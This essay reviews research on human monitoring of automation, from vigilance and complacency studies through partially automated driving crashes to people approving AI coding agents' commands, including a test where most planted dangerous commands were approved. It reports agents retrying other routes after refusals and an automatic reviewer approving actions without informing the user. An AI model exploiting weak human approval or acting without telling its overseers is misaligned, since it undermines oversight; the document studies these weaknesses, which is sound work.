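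Even the better version of this system missed one malfunction in eight, which would be terrible for an aircraft or a car. People evidently relax around a machine that is consistent, even if it is unreliable. Later experiments used more reliable systems. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in half an hour. Participants were less likely to notice the failure if they had other tasks, or if it came in the last ten minutes instead of the first ten. The vigilance decrement and complacency can therefore add up in the same person.

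*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes a classic experiment on automation bias in which students flew a simulated flight with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. Failing to act because the automation gave no prompt is called an omission error. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time even though the gauges in front of them contradicted it. An omission error could come from not looking at the gauges at all, so in practice it is hard to tell whether to call it complacency or bias.

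*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed that both problems come from how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks has to neglect something. If a pilot neglects the steering, the aircraft drifts off course within seconds, but if the pilot neglects a gauge that the automation monitors, usually nothing happens. People therefore give more attention to their manual tasks. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more they trust the automation and the less they check it. A failure can reverse this, but only if they notice it.

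On this account, people can look at contradictory information without taking it in, so an eye tracker showing that a human monitor is looking at the road can't prove that the monitor would react.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent mainly when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that this happens to experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI when they work just outside their own field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

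A safety driver with nothing else to do may still monitor poorly, despite the 1993 result for people with a single task, because a driver can take out a phone and a laboratory participant can't. People with little to do on the job tend to find another activity, and the Tempe driver introduced the competing task herself. The attentional account also does little to explain why people with no second task still stop paying attention, which the vigilance research explains better.

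Some kinds of training help. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, but even they did not check everything needed to confirm a diagnosis.

### When not checking is reasonable

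Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that none of this proves the monitors did anything wrong. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argued that a person with several things to watch can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal monitor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. A missed failure is therefore not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Moray later suggested the word "eutactic" for someone who checks exactly as often as the situation warrants, with complacent people checking too little and sceptical people too much.

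The early experiments are open to a strong objection. The right rate of checking depends on how much worse a missed malfunction is than a tracking error, and without agreement on that, nobody can say whether catching a third of the failures was too few. Bahner and colleagues improved on these experiments by counting the checks a participant needed to verify a diagnosis. But full verification is the right standard only if an error is serious enough to justify the time.

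A simple rule captures the idea. Let *q* be the chance that the automation has failed on a given item, *D* the damage that a check would prevent if it has, and *c* the cost of looking. Checking pays when

*q* × *D* > *c*

Suppose that checking an item takes one minute and prevents 200 minutes of repair work if the automation has failed. Checking is then worthwhile if the automation fails more than once in 200 items. If it fails once in 10,000, checking every item takes 50 minutes for each minute of repair work it prevents, so a person who stops checking is making the right decision.

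The quality of the check also matters. If a glance catches only one failure in ten, *D* shrinks to 20 minutes, and the failure rate has to exceed one in 20 before the glance is worthwhile. People who stop looking at displays they can't interpret may be following this rule, knowingly or not.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) includes a test of the rule on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed figures that another AI had extracted from companies' financial statements. The experimenters told the model how common errors were and let it check figures by looking up individual lines of the original statements. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where the stated costs broke even. All 20 times that the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges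 that this result is not direct evidence about people. The result still illustrates a weakness of the rule, since a reviewer who checks nothing cannot discover that the stated error rate is wrong.

The rule gives good results only if the person who does the check also bears the loss. In Tempe, a pedestrian bore nearly all of it. Suppose the monitor bears 5% of the loss, or 10 of the 200 minutes. If the system fails on 2% of items, skipping a check saves one minute and loses an average of 4 minutes across everyone affected. The monitor loses only 0.2 of those minutes, so a self-interested monitor will skip the check unless the failure rate exceeds 10%.

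*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports some support for this from six experiments with 1,370 participants. People with little accountability for monitoring an AI's output were more likely to confirm false information, and complex tasks and heavy workloads made the effect worse. Holding monitors accountable makes them bear some of the loss, but it could also encourage them to check for show, or to check everything when that isn't worth the time.

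The rule also fails when people underestimate *q*, which is easy to do after a run of good results. A hundred correct items in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, and in the example above, checking was worthwhile at any rate over 0.5%.

Checking less then makes people's estimate of the failure rate worse. Suppose someone checks one item in ten and assumes the rest are correct because nobody complained. They will notice only a tenth of the failures, so a failure rate of one in 100 will look like one in 1,000, which seems to justify checking even less. Dividing the failures found by the number of items checked avoids this mistake, but few people keep the records to do it. Past records also don't help much when a software update or a new kind of task has changed the failure rate.

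Moray and Inagaki are right that it can be correct to check automation only rarely, but the conditions for this are demanding. Someone using a spell checker on a private email meets them fairly well. A monitor who has replaced a safeguard usually meets them poorly, because the job is to protect strangers from a rare and serious hazard.

### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further than Moray and Inagaki and questioned the concept of complacency itself. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), they compared it to the everyday theories people use to explain behaviour. Researchers tended to define complacency with other broad terms, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking it down into measurable parts. Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that such concepts are hard to prove wrong and spread too easily from one setting to another.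 An investigator sees that an operator missed something, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then cites complacency as the cause.

In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended several concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had criticised. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcome and use them to make predictions that might fail. For example, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers whose conflict-detection aid had failed, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). They measured where the controllers looked separately from whether they caught the conflict, and found that those who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

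The reply works for laboratory studies, where experimenters change the automation's reliability and predict the effect on monitoring. The charge still applies to many accident reports. Bruce Landsberg of the NTSB, for instance, used "automation complacency" for both the Tempe driver's distraction and Uber's decision to remove the second person from its cars. One psychological mechanism probably doesn't explain both, since the driver was looking at a screen and the managers were making a staffing decision. The camera provides an independent measure of the driver's inattention, but calling it complacency adds little unless there is also reason to think she would have watched the road more closely with a less reliable system.

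Definitions of complacency have also multiplied since 2004. Le and Kunz define AI complacency as the tendency to intentionally neglect checking an AI's output. For Parasuraman and Manzey, a person's attention can shift without a decision to shift it, and the person may even look straight at the evidence and fail to use it. Holding people accountable is a plausible remedy for deliberate neglect but a weaker one for a lapse they aren't aware of. Investigators who name complacency as a cause of an accident should therefore specify which kind they mean and how they know.

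### Checking what an AI model recommends

Recent experiments have tested whether people catch the errors of modern AI systems, and some have varied how often the AI is wrong. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and zero in the next three.

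The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, and in the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than physicians judging without it. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline.

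Half of the participants had to give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. This method, which researchers call cognitive forcing, didn't protect them against automation bias, even though they had already thought about the evidence. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial diagnoses had not become less accurate, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgment fell before their trust in the AI did.

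The last block also had a deliberate fault in which the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording. Initial diagnoses based on the same mismatched material were no worse than before, so the mismatch alone probably doesn't explain the drop. A larger limitation is that the AI always got worse in the same order and within a single session, unlike most hospital malfunctions.

Other experiments found similar deference with different tasks:

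- In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. The researchers varied how often the faces belonged to different people, and in every experiment accuracy fell steeply when the AI's advice was wrong.
- *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which confidence was low. A form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.
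- In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), 639 participants reviewed AI-assisted writing with 12 planted errors, such as fabricated citations and logical fallacies. They caught 54% on average, and even the best of the four groups caught only 61%.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Participants who viewed AI favourably were also less likely to correct them.

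Explanations can make people worse at catching an AI's errors, although designers often add them to help people check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people verified an AI's answers against a source document. Some had only the document, while others also had either relevant passages from it or an explanation written by a language model. Both aids saved time without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations increased people's trust in the AI and their reliance on it, and people detected fewer of its errors. The passages, which gave people evidence to judge without recommending a conclusion, reduced reliance.

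Deference to AI varies, however. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), education experts reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if they thought an AI had given it. When it was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) suggests that instructions can help. In simulated medical tasks, a warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias people picked up from it. The participants were not medical professionals, and a warning may lose its effect once someone has seen a few hundred correct answers.

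Errors were much more common in these experiments than they are in the output of a good AI system. They had to be, because if an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, a participant would have to check about 10,000 outputs to meet ten errors. Wolfe's results suggest that people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were that rare. On the other hand, mistakes in most of these studies had no consequences, and people may be more careful when a patient's health is at stake. But the radiologists missed 30% of cancers even at work, which is a reason not to count on people being more careful.

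## Supervising a car that drives itself

Many car owners now monitor an automated system while it drives, as the Tempe safety driver was paid to do. Their cars have partial automation, or Level 2 on the industry's scale, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 2 car often gives no warning before it makes a mistake, so the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

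### The steps of a takeover

To take over, a driver has to notice a problem, understand the traffic around the car, decide what to do, and then brake or steer. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed these steps in a simulator with 60 people, some of whom read or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself at 120 km/h. After the car asked for a takeover, 90% of the highly distracted drivers had completed each step within these times:

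| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

These drivers were in control of the car several seconds before they understood the traffic, if checking the mirror and speedometer is a fair sign of understanding. At 120 km/h, a car travels 400 to 500 m in 12 to 15 seconds. Even people who had watched the road while the car drove reacted later than manual drivers.

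Average times are much shorter. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, only five of which used a real car. They found an average of 2.72 seconds between the request or hazard and the driver's first action. The average for partial automation was 2.14 seconds. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, while looking at something the driver didn't have to hold added 0.29. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first. The first-takeover time is probably more relevant, because a driver on a real road may meet a particular failure only once.

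Drivers can take back control quickly but do it badly. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned distracted drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they would reach a crashed vehicle. Drivers with five seconds began braking after 2.06 seconds on average, and those with seven after 3.10. The faster group checked their mirrors less and braked more often when they could have steered around the crash. Both groups manoeuvred two to three times as hard as people who had been driving manually throughout, so the two extra seconds did not make up for having been distracted. Each group had only 5 to 15 people.

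A takeover request can draw a driver's attention away from the road. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) describes a study in which 30 Volvo employees rode on a public road in a car that seemed to drive itself, while someone in the back seat secretly controlled it. They were free to look away until they received a takeover request. At the moment of the request, 37% were looking at the road. One second later only 8% were, because the message appeared on the instrument display and they looked there to read it. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving.

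Drivers usually initiate takeovers in everyday traffic. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers and found that in about two thirds of those with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. They also examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it.

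When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system disengaged. This delay doesn't mean that they handled the takeover badly. Drivers often took over because the gap was closing, and a car keeps closing in until it has slowed to the speed of the one ahead. A safe margin therefore has to cover the time until the danger peaks as well as the driver's reaction time.

### Eyes on the danger, but no reaction

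All these times assume that the driver realises the car needs help. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested that assumption in three track experiments with a total of 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid.

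Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to mistaken expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

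The 28% figure may overstate the problem on public roads. Some people would knowingly drive over a garbage bag, and participants on a test track may assume that nobody would let them be harmed. But they had supervised the car for only half an hour, and an owner may trust it more after months of good experience.

A driver who looks away and a driver who wrongly trusts the automation can crash in the same way, but the two problems need different remedies. An eye-tracking camera can detect only the first. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either build automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving. Requiring the driver to keep steering is one way to make that clear, although it gives up some of the convenience that people pay for.

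### What drivers do when the system is on

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners on highways with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. Immediately after they engaged it, hands-free driving rose by 32%, and they looked down or at the centre screen more often. Their attention did not decline further as the drive went on, as it would have with a vigilance decrement. The early change looks more like a decision about how much supervision the system needs.

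*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* analysed 290 cases in which drivers switched Autopilot off in non-critical situations. Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than with it off, and fewer of those glances were related to driving. Of their glances down or towards the centre screen, 22% lasted more than two seconds, a length that earlier research on manual driving had linked to a higher crash risk.

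Drivers can become less attentive as they gain experience with partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, lent people cars with Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. Letting go of the wheel completely also became over 12 times likelier than in manual driving once they were used to the system.

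A later study of 29 drivers with the same system found a less clear trend. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third stayed about the same, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system.

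Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where a glance at a phone is less dangerous. Some of the extra distraction is therefore probably less risky than it looks, although a stationary vehicle can appear on an easy stretch too.

### Learning to satisfy the reminder

Carmakers use attention reminders to keep drivers engaged. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded over a month to the reminders in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then added beeps. If the driver still did nothing, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

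The drivers received 3,858 reminders in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. Around half were false alarms, given when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. The drivers still responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Unlike the operators who ignored unreliable alarms in other studies, they had a strong reason to respond, because unanswered reminders became more annoying and could end in a lockout.

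Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Video showed that the drivers had become less attentive. Around the reminders, they looked away more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to respond, so the fall in escalated warnings, seen alone, could be mistaken for better attention.

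The reminders changed only the behaviour that the car measured. IIHS finds this fairly hopeful, since drivers who learn to nudge a wheel might also learn to watch the road if the system checked for that. However, lockouts did not work on everyone. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts in the study.

### Williston, Culver City and BlueCruise

The first fatal Autopilot crash that US authorities investigated happened near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016, when a Tesla hit a truck that was turning left across its path. According to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*, the NTSB found that the system was not designed to identify a crossing truck and could not do so. The car neither slowed down nor warned the driver. The NTSB also criticised the lack of safeguards against using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. *Adaptive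 automation* reports that the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit where such systems work and find better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged.

A Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, on January 22, 2018, injuring nobody. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that the Tesla was following a large vehicle at about 21 mph when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid the fire truck. With no vehicle ahead to follow, Autopilot accelerated towards the 80 mph the driver had set. The collision warning sounded 0.49 seconds before impact, automatic emergency braking never activated, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph.

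Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. Its rules allowed this because, on a highway, it waited three minutes before the first reminder to hold the wheel if there was a vehicle ahead, and two minutes if there wasn't. Between 8 and 25 mph it waited ten minutes. The car had slowed to below 25 mph before the crash, so the driver got no reminder in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, even though his hands were off the wheel or touching it too lightly to register the whole time.

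An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time, but only narrowly. The vehicle ahead left the lane three to four seconds before impact. In the last three seconds, the Tesla sped up from 21 to 31 mph and covered about 35 m. With three seconds' warning, a driver who reacted in 2.14 seconds, the average for partial automation, would have been travelling at 28 mph with about 11 m left. That is just enough to stop at 7 m/s² if the brakes reach full force at once. With four seconds' warning, the same driver would have stopped about 14 m short of the truck. The acceleration used up much of the margin. At a steady 21 mph, even a driver with three seconds' warning would have stopped about 8 m short.

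It's unclear whether this driver looked away or wrongly trusted the system. He told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but did not see the fire truck. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or another device, but he denied it. According to a summary in ISHN, an industrial safety magazine, the probable cause included his inattention, his overreliance on the system, his use of it against the manufacturer's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

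Tesla said it had since shortened the intervals between warnings. It also told Fortune (2019) that owners had driven billions of miles with Autopilot and that, according to its data, they were safer than drivers without assistance. That comparison is weak evidence because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A fair comparison would need similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads.

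Two crashes in early 2024 showed the limits of one system that uses cameras to watch the driver's eyes, which should work better than a sensor in the steering wheel. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on some highways. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stationary car at about 75 mph, killing the driver of that car. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing the drivers of both. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. As in Culver City and on Victor and colleagues' test track, a vehicle ahead had moved aside moments earlier and left the obstacle in the car's path.

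According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a brief glance at the road was enough to reset Ford's distraction timer. The timer therefore could not detect the distraction of the San Antonio driver, who kept looking at the car's screen and only briefly at the road. The system also could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert. She was also impaired and speeding, so better eye monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

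The NTSB also objected that Ford let drivers turn off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise. The braking systems of the time probably could not have handled either crash, since both cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed at night. Still, the option lets an owner drive with automation on and automatic emergency braking off, as in the Tempe crash.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, was slower than the NTSB to blame the design. CCJ's *Reliance on autonomous systems the cause of fatal Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017) reported that NHTSA's inquiry into the Williston crash found the driver's inattention at fault. In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles.

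NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that gave the driver so little to do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with more prominent reminders and stricter checks.

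In April 2024, NHTSA closed that investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate. Cars with the update had continued to crash, and NHTSA's first tests of them had raised concerns. Owners also had to opt in to parts of the update and could easily reverse them. The drivers who most need a safeguard against inattention are probably the least likely to choose an optional one.

### Owners, safety drivers and remote staff

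Google's self-driving project had the same problem years earlier. In 2012, it let employees use a highway system on their commutes after they promised to watch the road the whole time. Cameras in the cars recorded one employee turning around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone, according to the project's monthly report for October 2015. Google dropped the highway system and decided to build a car that would not need its passengers to supervise it.

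Tesla and Ford kept the human supervisor and tried to improve the reminders. This put a useful product on the road much sooner, and a partly automated car with an attentive driver may well be safer than either alone. But Google's employees stopped watching even though they had agreed to the rules and knew that cameras were recording them. Ordinary owners have less reason to be careful than those employees had.

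Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016, continued to use trained safety drivers in its test cars, and its figures are among the best evidence in favour of human monitors. For 2019, Waymo reported 6.1 million miles of automated driving with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona. In a dataset that also included a small number of miles without safety drivers, it counted 18 actual contacts with other vehicles, people or objects. It then simulated what would have happened if the safety drivers had not taken over when they did, and found another 29 contacts.

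If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have happened. They probably missed fewer than 38% of the dangers. That figure counts all 18 actual contacts as misses, but a safety driver can do little about a car that runs into the back of a stationary one. The company ran the simulations itself, and most of the contacts were minor.

A monitor also needs working controls within reach. On November 8, 2017, a truck in Las Vegas backed into a self-driving shuttle with an attendant on board. The NTSB mainly blamed the truck driver, but Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the agency said one contributing factor was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. When Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat, where a person can see the road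 but has no steering wheel or brake pedal.

Remote staff advise the car instead of supervising it continuously. Waymo, which opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, explained in 2024 that its cars can request advice from these staff, for example about which lanes are closed. The car's software stays in control and determines how to use the answer. This suits a car that has slowed down or stopped because its software is uncertain, since the person then has time to look around through its cameras. It doesn't help when the software makes a mistake without detecting it, as Autopilot did in Culver City, because the car sends no request. A remote assistant there would have had only three or four seconds to notice the fire truck and stop the car.

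## Approving the actions of AI agents

In a 2026 test by the AI company Anthropic, 1,053 people approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands from a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Approving such an agent's actions should be much easier than supervising a moving car, because the agent waits at each permission prompt until someone responds. Its user has time to look around before answering, as Waymo's remote staff do when a stopped car requests advice.

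### From proposed command to decision

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to delete a program's old build files and recompile the program. The agent's language model proposes a command, such as `make clean && make`. Before the command runs, the software around the model checks it against a list of rules that allow or block commands. If no rule applies, the software shows the programmer a prompt with the command's text. The programmer can allow the command once, allow it and turn off prompts for similar commands, or refuse it. After a refusal, the agent often tries another way to complete the task.

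The text of a command may reveal little about what it will do. In this example, a file in the project defines what "clean" deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses the same command to show how one line can be harmless in one project folder and harmful in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A careful user could read the script first, which might take several minutes.

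Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something other than what the interviewee expected.

Users may also not know which actions an agent took without asking them. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved actions without telling the user. In one case, it let the chatbot create a draft email. A draft does little harm, but a user with that setting would reasonably expect to see every request.

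### How the job differs from a safety driver's

| | Safety driver | Person approving an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Watches the road continuously | Makes many separate decisions |
| Time to respond | A few seconds | Usually as long as needed |
| If the person does nothing | The car drives on | The agent waits |
| Where the danger appears | On the road, often without a warning | In the prompt, if it is visible at all |
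| Other work | Should have none | Often in the middle of a project |

An AI agent waiting at a permission prompt does no harm while its user is away, whereas a car keeps moving when its driver stops watching. Something can go wrong only if the user approves the action, so the main risk is approving out of habit rather than being absent or reacting slowly.

Several findings about attention probably also apply to people who approve AI agents' actions. Like baggage screeners, they look for rare targets, and dangerous commands are probably even rarer than the tools in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. Accidental keypresses may do more harm here, because an approved command may finish before the user can take it back.

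The research on complacency is also relevant, because programmers usually answer approval prompts while other work competes for their attention. Automation bias may add to the problem, since an agent that proposes a command is in effect recommending it.

The classic vigilance decrement fits less well, because a prompt stays until the approver answers it. Approvers may still get worse over a session, but probably because they have learned that the commands they are asked to approve are nearly always harmless. That is closer to the cry-wolf effect, with each prompt about a harmless command acting as a false alarm. Takeover times from driving simulators don't apply, because approvers don't have to regain control within seconds.

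In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students responded better to an unreliable alarm when they could check it against other data. People who approve an AI agent's actions can usually check too, which should help them, but only if they can find the relevant information and think checking is worth the effort.

### What approval rates can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are approving prompts reflexively.

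The rate alone is poor evidence for that. If 97% of the commands are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Let *p* be the share of commands that are dangerous, *r* the share of harmless ones that the user refuses, and *m* the share of dangerous ones that the user misses. Then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *pm*

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they would prefer a different command. A user who approves 5% of the dangerous commands has an overall approval rate of 96.9%, and a user who approves 95% of them has a rate of 97.0%. Anthropic could not distinguish these two users by their approval rates, although the second approves 19 times as many dangerous commands.

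Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan is easier to disagree with than a command because it describes a whole approach in ordinary language. A user may reject it because it is too complicated or because the agent misunderstood the task.

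A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. When asked why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% named a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. Users probably find more to object to in plans, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 39% and 3% is due to attention.

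Better evidence would include how long people spend on each prompt. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when the agent's operations become more complex. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a more direct test. The tester plants harmless but clearly incorrect proposals among the real ones, records whether the reviewer notices, and blocks the planted action before it takes effect. Anthropic's experiment was similar, except that the planted command looked dangerous.

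### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated approval check, on the same commands.

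The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed. The remaining two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
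| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the check could have stopped a command, 110 would have got through, compared with 116 for the check alone. The testers added very little, partly because the two didn't fail independently. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. This gap is bigger than chance would usually produce, but one or two unusual commands could explain it if the vendor used only a few different ones.

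People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. This is the clearest evidence so far of approval fatigue, though Anthropic's article doesn't say how the vendor chose when to swap the prompt. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so differences between testers, rather than fatigue, may explain some of the fall.

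Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangers even at the start. Shorter sessions would do little to prevent those misses. Some testers may have picked up a habit of approving prompts in their ordinary work, or may not have understood the commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but they are labeled paid developers in a chart from the announcement, so it is hard to judge how much they knew about coding agents.

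Rarity can't fully explain the 86% miss rate either. That rate is far above the 30% that Wolfe and colleagues found for rare tools in luggage, and that Evans and colleagues found for radiologists looking for cancer during their regular work. Both of those groups were there to look for the target, while Anthropic's testers were there to write code and the prompts interrupted them.

The test environment probably made the result worse than it would be in everyday use. Testers had none of their own files at risk and could reasonably assume that the vendor's environment contained nothing valuable. A programmer who might lose a week's work has much more reason to read the prompt. Low stakes don't explain the decline during sessions, though, since the stakes were the same throughout.

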